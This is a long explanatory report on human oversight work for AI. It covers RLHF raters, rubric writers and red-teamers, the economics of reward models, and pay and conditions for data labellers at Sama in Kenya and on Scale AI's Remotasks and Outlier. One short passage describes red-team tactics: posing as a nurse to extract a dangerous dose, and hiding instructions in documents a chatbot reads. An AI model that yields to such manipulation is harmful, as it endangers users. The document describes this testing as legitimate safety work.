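# Will human oversight of AI be a mass occupation or a narrow elite market?

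## The work people do to train and check AI, and how its market could develop

Companies that develop AI pay people to write example answers, choose between a model's outputs, set grading criteria and look for failures. A data worker is anyone paid to produce, label or judge the data that trains or tests an AI system. The term covers both a labeller in Nairobi who sorts violent text for a low hourly wage and a lawyer or doctor who reviews a model's work for a professional fee.

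Developers need this work because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Instead, they collect human judgements and train the model towards outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of the main ways people oversee AI systems. How many people it will employ, and on what terms, depends a good deal on what the tasks require.

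### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a common blood-pressure drug. A good reply warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

Before a model answers users' questions, data workers write replies to similar questions, called demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate. The workers need to write clearly and know enough to be right. Longer demonstrations take more time, and early ones were short. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Half the demonstrations for customers' prompts were 39 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), which is a sentence or two. A competent writer can produce that in minutes, but a professional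 needs much longer to write out the solution to a tax problem or a difficult diagnosis.

Next, the model produces two replies to the ibuprofen question, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. This choice is called a preference comparison. Generalist raters have no professional credential in the subject, while expert evaluators have one or have equivalent academic knowledge, and may also write tasks and solutions.

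Comparisons are the easiest step to time, because the software can log when an item opens and when the rater clicks. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how well software can simulate individual raters, 21 people judged 100 items in each dataset. A simple judgement took them just under a minute, excluding long idle pauses, and explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards added almost five minutes. Harder material also takes longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters compared two long answers to deliberately difficult queries in an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. Marking the passages they liked or disliked raised the average only to 455 seconds, presumably because they had already done the reading. The number of comparisons is therefore only a rough guide to the hours worked.

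The developer's engineers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. This step takes computing time and engineering skill but no further work from raters.

For subjects where picking the better of two answers is too crude a judgment, an expert may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. A rubric for an answer about ibuprofen might give two points for mentioning the kidneys and take away three for telling the user to stop a prescribed drug. A model grader, an AI system that scores another model's outputs, can then apply the rubric to any number of replies. Writing a rubric takes longer than choosing between two answers because the expert has to anticipate good answers that nobody has given yet and bad answers that look good.

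The last role is the red-teamer, who deliberately looks for harmful or insecure behaviour. They might pose as a nurse and press the chatbot for a dangerous dose, or hide an instruction in a document the chatbot has to read. Some attacks take persistence and a feel for language, while others require a security engineer's training. The work has no natural end, so a budget or deadline usually determines how long it lasts.

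Newer AI systems carry out tasks as well as answer questions. To train them, developers build simulated workplaces or software settings, called training environments, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. People still have to design the tasks and decide what counts as success.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The reward model gives every output a single number. If reply A has the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

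P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the careful ibuprofen reply scores 1.2 and a breezier one scores 0.2, the difference is 1. Since 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the careful reply. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by convention, and they set the average score of the human demonstrations to 0.

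Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had used the same rule two years earlier to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks the careful reply, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the breezy one, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Over many raters, the penalty is lowest when the predicted share matches the real one. If 27 raters in 100 consistently prefer the breezy reply, their choices only narrow the gap between the scores, and the careful reply still scores higher.

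The chatbot now writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A second term in the calculation penalises the chatbot for drifting far from the version that imitated the demonstrations. Without it, training can settle on odd outputs that score well only because they resemble nothing the raters ever judged. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular later method, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly, so it needs the same kind of human data.)

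This design matters for the labour market mainly because each human judgement can help train a model on many replies. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 practice replies, and no person had to label any of them.

Improving a chatbot renews demand for raters in two ways. First, a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those the raters saw, so developers need new comparisons as the chatbot improves. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and brought in more raters along the way. Second, the choices get harder. As Llama 2 improved, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal, which gives a developer reason to look for raters who can see finer differences.

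However, an AI system can also supply the preference itself. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The human figure applies a list price for generic classification work to a 304-word item, and the estimate leaves out the training of raters and the higher price of experts. It is reasonable for simple comparisons in 2023 but unreliable for work such as a doctor's judgement. Even so, it was an early sign that the simplest and most common task was also the cheapest to automate.

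### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI was already choosing RLHF workers with some care when it trained InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and six out of seven for the written replies. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those hired received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

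The arrangement followed the 2020 summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues paid workers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they made, and paid them for the training period. They dismissed the weakest performers as the work went on.

The InstructGPT team was small but produced a lot of data. It wrote or answered about 13,000 training prompts as demonstrations and ranked outputs for another 33,000. Raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which was efficient because ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained on this data to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

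These contractors seem to have been well-educated generalists rather than an elite, many of them from low-wage countries and all working under close supervision, so they don't fit the usual contrast between crowd and expert. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Nearly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. Most thought the pay was fair, but this is weak evidence because the client ran the survey and the respondents had all passed its screening.

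### Developer, vendor, contractor

A developer that wants human data can recruit freelancers itself, as OpenAI partly did in 2022, or go to a data vendor, a company that recruits data workers and sells their output. Prominent vendors include Turing, Mercor and Scale AI. The developer specifies the task and the quality it will accept. The vendor finds people, tests them, assigns the work and pays them, usually as independent contractors and sometimes through another staffing firm. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models, outside "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who compare outputs, rate them against criteria and test the models for weaknesses.

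Contracts between AI developers, vendors and contractors commonly include confidentiality terms. These may bar a vendor from naming its customer and a contractor from describing the project, which the contractor may know only by a code name. The terms protect trade secrets but make the market very hard to measure. A developer's published headcount leaves out contractors, and a vendor may advertise how many people have registered rather than how many worked last month. Adding up vendors' figures counts someone with accounts at three vendors three times, and outsiders can't match the records to remove the duplicates.

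Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models and found that nearly all the detail on who the raters were and how developers chose them dated from 2022 and 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on what they make public, including data workers' pay, locations and protections. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that, among developers that acknowledged using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages. The average overall transparency score then fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Part of that drop may reflect new questions and a different set of companies, but companies still tend to score poorly on data acquisition, the group of questions that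 includes labour, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page.

Chalkidis suggests three possible causes for the silence: industrial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new abilities, and the replacement of human data by model-generated data. These have opposite implications for employment, but outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that conceals ten thousand raters from one that has stopped using them.

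### Who should do the judging

The number and kind of people a developer needs also depend on why it consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators that developers tend to treat as one.

Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, judging cases the designers don't have time to judge. The right person to hire is whoever best reproduces the designers' choices, and the designers lose nothing by overruling a rater they think is mistaken. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

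When raters' judgments are used as evidence, the raters know something that the designers don't. The developer needs to hire experts for questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen interferes with a particular drug. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, the developer needs a representative sample or people with a good sense of local opinion, and professional credentials don't matter.

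Authority is the least familiar of the three. The raters' decision counts because they are a random or representative group with some standing to settle a question for everybody else. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". This role suits questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. One objection is that the company still picks the questions and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that organisations sometimes bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies, but accepts that the company has to consent. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent while keeping control, and so appear to have given up responsibility that it still has.

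Mixing the roles carelessly spoils the data. If a developer wants to learn what the public thinks but drops raters who disagree with its staff, it loses the information it paid for. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with InstructGPT, because it selected raters both for agreement with its researchers and for their own sense of what different groups would find offensive. Coyne proposes using separate raters and instructions for style, factual accuracy, offensiveness and political questions.

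Coyne draws no conclusions about employment, but some follow. Extension favours a small, stable team that knows what the designers want. The team can live anywhere, so moving the work to countries where pay is lower does it little harm. Evidence about facts favours expert evaluators in every field the model covers. Authority needs many people but only a little of each person's time, much like jury service, so a developer could consult a very broad public without creating a mass occupation.

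### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

The market could develop in four ways.

- **A mass occupation.** Very large numbers of people do this work as their main job, with pay and conditions that vary but no sharp break between levels.
- **A narrow elite.** AI systems take over routine judging, and developers buy human feedback mostly from a small group of specialists.
- **A split market.** A few well-paid experts work alongside a large, insecure crowd, and people seldom cross from one group to the other.
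- **A part of ordinary jobs.** Radiologists check AI-drafted reports and programmers review AI-written code as part of the work they already do. Oversight is everywhere, and almost nobody has it as an occupation.

Five measures can distinguish a mass occupation from a narrow elite market. Headcount is the number of people who did any paid work in a period. Full-time equivalents are the total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job. The wage-bill share is each tier's share of total pay. The pay ratio is the typical hourly rate of experts divided by that of generalists. Movement between tiers is the proportion of generalists who reach expert-level work within, say, two years.

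| Measure | Mass occupation | Narrow elite | Split market | Part of ordinary jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Very large | Small | Large, mostly in the lower tier | Few specialists, many who do some |
| Full-time equivalents | High | Low | Well below headcount in the lower tier | High, but inside other jobs |
| Wage-bill share | Mostly generalists | Mostly experts | Experts far above their share of heads | Hidden in ordinary salaries |
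| Pay ratio | Modest | Few generalists left to compare | High | Follows the existing professions |
| Movement between tiers | Common | Entry by outside credentials | Rare | Careers follow the profession |

No single measure of this work is enough, and headcount is the most misleading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of openly released reward models, relied on fewer than 20 raters, some of them unpaid authors of the paper. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, each taking between ten seconds and five minutes. If the average was one minute, the raters together would have worked 33 to 50 hours a week, roughly one full-time job.

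By the same arithmetic, Meta's million comparisons, spread over 14 weeks of 40 hours, amount to about 28 full-time jobs at 57 seconds per comparison, or about 208 at 419 seconds. Both figures are rough and leave out prompt-writing, training and checking. Still, they suggest that preference comparisons for one model, even on that scale, need not require many thousands of full-time jobs. If the workforce is that large, it must be because people are also doing other tasks, because there are many more projects, or because many people work very few hours.

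Oversight can look like a mass occupation when measured by headcount and an elite market when measured by pay. In a hypothetical market where 900 generalists earn $10 an hour, 100 experts earn $100, and everyone works the same hours, generalists are 90% of the workforce but experts receive 53% of the wages. The tenfold pay gap suggests a split, but whether there is one depends on whether workers can move between the tiers. It is a single market with a steep career ladder if generalists regularly train up into the better-paid work, but two separate markets serving the same customer if that work is open only to people who already have a medical licence or a doctorate.

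Oversight inside ordinary jobs is the hardest outcome to detect with these measures. If a hospital's radiologists spend an hour a day correcting AI drafts, the hospital doesn't pay a data vendor or employ raters for that work, so the hour will show up only if someone asks the radiologists how they spend their time.

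## Kenyan labellers at Sama and the offshoring of low-paid work

Around the time that InstructGPT's forty contractors were ranking replies, OpenAI was paying for a simpler task in Nairobi, labelling violent, sexual and hateful text. It wanted the labels to train a filter that would screen such text from ChatGPT's replies and remove it from the training data of later models. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco data vendor that employed labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. This is one of the best documented cases in AI of offshoring, the practice of moving work to countries where pay is lower. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, drew on four interviews with labellers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

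### Pay and quotas on the OpenAI contract

Around three dozen people worked in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages they labelled ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the quota was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each.

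Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a bonus of around $70 for the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. The senior labellers who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax but wouldn't say which jobs paid near the top. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, presumably before tax.

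All four labellers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

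### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The table compares that rate with what workers took home.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, minimum | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeller, all targets exceeded | $1.44 | 12% |
| Senior labeller, all targets met | $2.00 | 16% |
| Sama's stated range | $1.46 to $3.74 | 12% to 30% |

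These shares understate what Sama spent on labour. They leave out tax, and Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. If one senior labeller checked the work of five juniors and OpenAI paid only for the juniors' hours, the senior's take-home pay would add 40 cents to each paid hour, bringing the total to $1.72, or 14% of the rate. The rest had to cover tax, team leaders, counselling, offices, computers, recruitment, idle time, management in San Francisco, and any profit. Neither company has published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how large any profit was.

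The labels were not especially cheap for OpenAI, despite the workers' low wages. If OpenAI paid for the whole nine-hour shift, each passage cost 45 to 75 cents under the quota the workers reported, or $1.61 under the quota Sama reported. The 2023 estimate for a human preference comparison was 67 cents.

The contract was also small, originally worth about $200,000, of which OpenAI says it paid about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours of work, or about six people working full time for a year. The labels went into a safety filter for one of the world's best-known products, but producing them created hardly any lasting employment.

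### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, some of them in categories illegal under US law. Sama said that OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot immediately and gave notice that it was ending all its OpenAI projects. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted the most serious category and had not opened the files.

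Four Sama employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, an investigation TIME had published on 14 February into the company's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true. Sama delivered the last labels to OpenAI in March, eight months early. It moved most of the labellers to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

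In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all text labelling and content moderation, including its work under a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and focus on labelling images and video. The change eliminated about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

### The lawsuits and Sama's liquidation

Most of the people who have sued over this kind of work in Kenya are content moderators, who decide which posts stay on a platform, rather than data workers in the strict sense. But they had the same employer as the labellers and handled similar material, and their cases could settle whether a Kenyan worker can hold the client responsible as well as the vendor.

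Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Motaung alleges that misleading job adverts amounted to forced labour and trafficking, and that Sama fired him for trying to form a union. He wants compensation, and he wants outsourced moderators to get the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees. Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Meta says it never employed him.

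A larger group sued in March 2023 over the closure of the moderation office. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination* records their claim that Majorel, the vendor that took over the contract, refused to hire former Sama staff. The 187 plaintiffs want $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya, the workers' most important win so far. In February 2026 the employment court postponed its rulings in both cases, and neither had reached trial.

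*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports on a newer case, in which 30 former Sama workers are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Sama and Meta. They labelled images, audio and video for Meta's AI, including footage from its smart glasses. They allege that Sama gave them sexual and violent material without support and used non-disclosure agreements to keep them quiet, and they want the court to void those agreements. Their exhibits include an exit form that bars departing staff from discussing the work for five years.

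Meta ended its contract with Sama in April 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, WHIO reported. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers, had put Sama's Kenyan workforce at just over 3,000, so the layoffs affected roughly a third of it. Sama planned to continue data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, but by November it was winding down and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that Sama cited the lawsuits in a letter to creditors. Losing the Meta contract probably also hurt the company.

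A vendor in liquidation may have little money for workers who win in court, so whether Meta is liable now matters even more. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, argues that the present model leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the organisation is calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

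Kenya's government, by contrast, has favoured outsourcing firms. President Ruto has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and other IT services, and parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* describes a petition against the bill by 35 workers, who say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The government is in effect counting on a mass occupation, and it fears that stricter liability would drive employers away.

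### Organising and pay in Kenya, 2025–26

More than 150 moderators, some of whom had worked on OpenAI's content, formed a union in May 2023. Labellers later set up their own group, the Data Labelers Association. It signed up 339 members in its first week (Computer Weekly, *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*) and had about 800 by October 2025, when it was planning a code of conduct for labelling platforms (AFP, 2025). It wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements (404 Media, *AI Is African Intelligence*). Its president, Joan Kinyua, argues in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that technology companies justify poor terms by treating the work as entry-level or temporary.

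By June 2026 the association had 1,100 members and had surveyed Kenyan data workers with WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data. According to the preliminary results in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and men 26,107 (about $200). After adjusting for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, reached WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which adds the costs that self-employed people bear, such as internet access and insurance. Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The survey had only 57 responses, recruited through the association's own channels during the Meta layoffs, so it is better evidence of what members experience than of average Kenyan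 pay.

Sama's own pay floor is firmer evidence. In August 2025 the company raised it to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork found this was above the minimum wage but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants. Fairwork gave the company three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. Sama refused to allow site access or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers recruited through unions, other contacts and social media. The sample is not representative, but Fairwork also checked company policies, and Sama made or promised 22 changes in response, including pay for compulsory meetings.

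Job security had improved less. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people with several years' service, and "benched" workers without pay between contracts. WageIndicator quotes a labeller with eight years' experience who says ordinary employers see no value in it. If that is typical, labelling doesn't lead to a career in Kenya, even though demand for labellers is steady.

### Low skill or low-wage location?

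Pay this low could reflect the simplicity of the tasks or local wages. A study of Egypt helps to separate the two. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers on Microworkers and Clickworker, platforms that break work into small tasks and pay for each one. Between May and September 2024, they posted an Arabic questionnaire as a task on both platforms and received 639 complete responses. They also held ten small focus groups on pay and professional identity.

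Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, well under half the minimum wage of $147. They earned $1.22 an hour, though, somewhat more than the national average of $1.01. Their monthly income was low mainly because they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. At that rate, 639 people work about as many hours as 196 full-time workers. The pay figures are approximate, since elsewhere the study gives average earnings over three months as $49 for women and $54 for men, which is hard to reconcile with $58.76 a month.

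Sixty per cent of these workers had a bachelor of science or a technical degree, yet only 12% also held a job that employers usually regard as highly skilled. These figures alone don't show that location explains their pay, because an engineer who transcribes audio gets the rate for transcription. Some workers believed that a degree even hurt their chances, and one wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering qualification.

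A cleaner test would compare pay for the same task across countries. Raymond and colleagues didn't do this, although one participant said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt pay $450 abroad. Court papers in the larger moderators' case offer a closer comparison. According to Muthoni, they allege pay of about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 in other countries, eight or nine times as much. The companies contest the case, and moderators in different countries handle different languages. Even so, the alleged gap is far larger than the raise for seniority on the OpenAI contract, where checking other people's work increased pay by at most about half.

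Location therefore seems to explain most of the difference in pay for similar work. Skill matters earlier, because it limits where the work can be sent. A task that needs only good English, an internet connection and a few days' training can go to dozens of countries, and the vendor can then pay the usual local wage in the one it picks.

### What counts as fair pay

Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended paying by local standards, saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", presumably by drawing people away from work such as teaching or nursing. A simpler defence is that people take these jobs because their alternatives are worse, and the labellers on the OpenAI contract were sorry to lose the income. Higher pay might also send the work elsewhere. Employers can leave quickly, as Scale AI's platform Remotasks did when it pulled out of Kenya in 2024.

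But Sama's pay looks worse by local standards than this defence implies. Its 2025 pay floor met the minimum wage but fell short of a living wage. The labellers' pay was also close to the legal minimum for a receptionist, though they spent the day reading accounts of abuse. The monthly bonus for reading this material was $70, or about 36 cents an hour.

Critics therefore judge labellers' pay by the harm the work does and by what the client pays. Local wages are a poor guide to compensation for harm, since trauma is no milder in a cheaper city. The Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused 'severe PTSD'* reports that more than 140 of about 190 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta had diagnoses of severe post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. People who sue are more likely to be ill than colleagues who don't, so this doesn't show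 the rate among labellers, but it is a large number for one office. Better pay would not have protected them. Limits on exposure, a real right to refuse and treatment that continues after the contract would probably do more, though they would also cost money.

The comparison with the client's price also has a weakness, because the $12.50 an hour paid for a whole organisation, not just the person reading. Meeting Motaung's demand for Meta's pay scale would remove much of the reason for putting the work in Nairobi. A smaller rise is harder to argue against. Doubling a junior labeller's minimum take-home pay would have added $1.32 an hour before tax, about 11% of the contract rate, or roughly $16,000 over the 12,000 hours that OpenAI paid for.

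## Scale AI's worldwide crowd on Remotasks and Outlier

Scale AI, the San Francisco data vendor that helped supply InstructGPT's contractors, built a far larger workforce than Sama, whose labellers worked in an office and were on a payroll. Scale's workers had neither arrangement and were recruited through two websites, Remotasks and Outlier. Remotasks began with image labelling, much of it for self-driving cars, and relied heavily on workers in low-wage countries. Outlier, which Scale started in 2023, collects chatbot feedback and advertises for people with strong credentials. Outlier says it has more than 900,000 "experts" in 52 countries, so if oversight is becoming a mass occupation, this should be one of the first places to see it.

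### From sign-up to payment

On Outlier, a recruit registers, proves their identity and takes tests in the subject or language they claim to know. Those who pass must then study a project's instructions, and often do practice tasks, before they can earn anything. Workers in five countries said that Outlier paid for little of their time in training and meetings, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

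The worker then waits for tasks to appear in a queue. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) describes a report by two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, which interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe. The platform releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Workers don't know when the next batch will arrive, and Outlier doesn't pay them for the wait. Tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes, and people who overran got half pay. At $30 an hour, a 20-minute task is worth $10, so someone who took 40 minutes would get $5, or $7.50 an hour.

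A reviewer, often another contractor, checks the finished task and can correct, score or reject it. Remotasks paid only for accepted tasks, once a week through PayPal, according to Mwanaspoti's *Online gig site Remotasks exits Kenya* (2024). Outlier advertises hourly rates, but Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) describes payment by the task. A strict time limit makes the two much alike, because either way the worker isn't paid for the extra time a slow or difficult item takes.

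Workers can lose their place on a project because they score poorly or because the customer ends it. They often keep their accounts but have no tasks. Scale can reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone. It classes these workers as independent contractors, a status that some of them have challenged in US courts.

### Higher credentials, similar tasks

Early Remotasks workers drew boxes around pedestrians or marked objects in laser scans of roads. The work took patience and some training but no degree. ChatGPT then created a rush for written feedback. Asplund's *LinkedIn for data labelers* estimates that Scale's annual recurring revenue grew from $215 million in 2022 to $760 million in 2023. In Outlier's announcement of a "new era", Scale said it created Outlier because language models needed data "requiring expertise across all domains of human knowledge".

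The entry requirements rose accordingly. In the job advert *PhD Data Partner, Contract*, Scale AI asked for a completed doctorate from people who would write and answer prompts in their field. By October 2025 Outlier was offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, the Malay language or computer coding in Spanish, AFP reported. The platform uses the word "expert" loosely, since millions of people speak Malay and fluency in it is not a professional credential.

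Scale AI now markets its contributors by profession and former employer. Its finance page mentions investment bankers and Goldman Sachs, and the projects it offers them include ranking model outputs, the same basic task that InstructGPT's generalists did. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (2026) reports that some Outlier workers, who had joined a platform for people with "strong credentials", were given much more menial work, scraping strangers' personal data from the internet. Credentials alone are therefore poor evidence that oversight is becoming elite work, because a vendor can recruit graduates and still give them crowd tasks.

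### Pay by country, before and after unpaid time

There are few good comparisons of pay for the same Outlier task in different countries, but an illicit trade in accounts is strong indirect evidence that location affects workers' pay or access to work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In such arrangements, the account's owner and the person doing the tasks split the wage. Few people would give up part of their pay unless the account gave them better rates or work they couldn't get at home.

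Unpaid time can erase much of the pay advantage of working in a rich country. One language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier paid around $4 an hour once all the unpaid work was included, and a US worker put the figure below $5. These are two people's estimates, and others presumably do better. But the estimates are plausible, since a job advertised at $15 an hour effectively pays $5 if only one hour in three is paid.

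The European interviews support the same conclusion. Most of the interviewees had degrees, and recruitment adverts had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour, yet the average income was about €1,200 a month, which IrpiMedia puts at 30% below the cost of living. A full-time worker on $30 an hour would make more than $4,800 a month, so these people must have had far fewer paid hours than a full-time worker, earned far less than the advertised rate, or probably both.

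### Late and missing pay in the Philippines

The most detailed evidence on Remotasks comes from the Philippines. In August 2023 the Washington Post published an investigation based on internal messages, payment records and interviews with 36 current and former workers. Former employees told the newspaper that at least 10,000 people there worked on the platform.

Early on, workers could make as much as $200 a week. In 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, rates on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to workers and screenshots the Post examined. The tasks may also have become smaller, so hourly pay may have fallen less sharply. The timing suggests that Filipinos were now competing with people who would accept less. As freelancers, they had no minimum wage to stop the fall.

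Payment was also unreliable. The Post described a 23-year-old, Charisse, who spent four hours on a task that should have earned her $2, but Remotasks paid her 30 cents. Even the full $2 would have come to only 50 cents an hour, which was below the Philippine minimum wage. Outsource Accelerator notes that the minimum was then $6 to $10 a day, or roughly 75 cents to $1.25 an hour over an eight-hour day.

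The Washington Post's *Scale AI’s Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay* reports that supervisors commonly posted notices of late or missing payments on Remotasks' internal messaging platform, on some projects several times in one month. Some supervisors blamed late or inaccurate work, and others gave no reason. Scale said that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare". That could be true of Remotasks as a whole, since the notices don't show what share of all payments were late or missing, but it could hardly be true of the projects with several notices in a month.

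Some workers said Remotasks deactivated their accounts after they tried to trace lost money, and government officials admitted they weren't sure how to regulate the platform, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Low pay has continued. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, cites a 2025 report in which Filipinos labelling self-driving-car data for Scale said they earned less than the legal minimum.

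### Leaving Kenya by email

Remotasks left Kenya even faster than it had cut rates in the Philippines. On 12 March 2024, workers began sharing an email in which the company said it was ending operations there "effective March 8, 2024", four days earlier. The site was already inaccessible, and thousands of young Kenyans had lost a source of income, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024). *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) reported that the email promised payment for completed work but gave no specific reason for the closure. Remotasks cut off Nigeria and Pakistan the same month, according to Rest of World reporting summarised by Gold.

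Some workers say they never got their money. Kenyan workers wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry that AirTM, which handled their payments, froze their accounts over claims that they had obtained the funds improperly, and sent the money back to Remotasks. Others told CBS News that Remotasks closed accounts the day before payday, citing policy violations. The company replied that it had paid for all work done "in line with our community guidelines". Some of the closures may have been justified, given the trade in borrowed accounts, but workers said they had no way to contest them.

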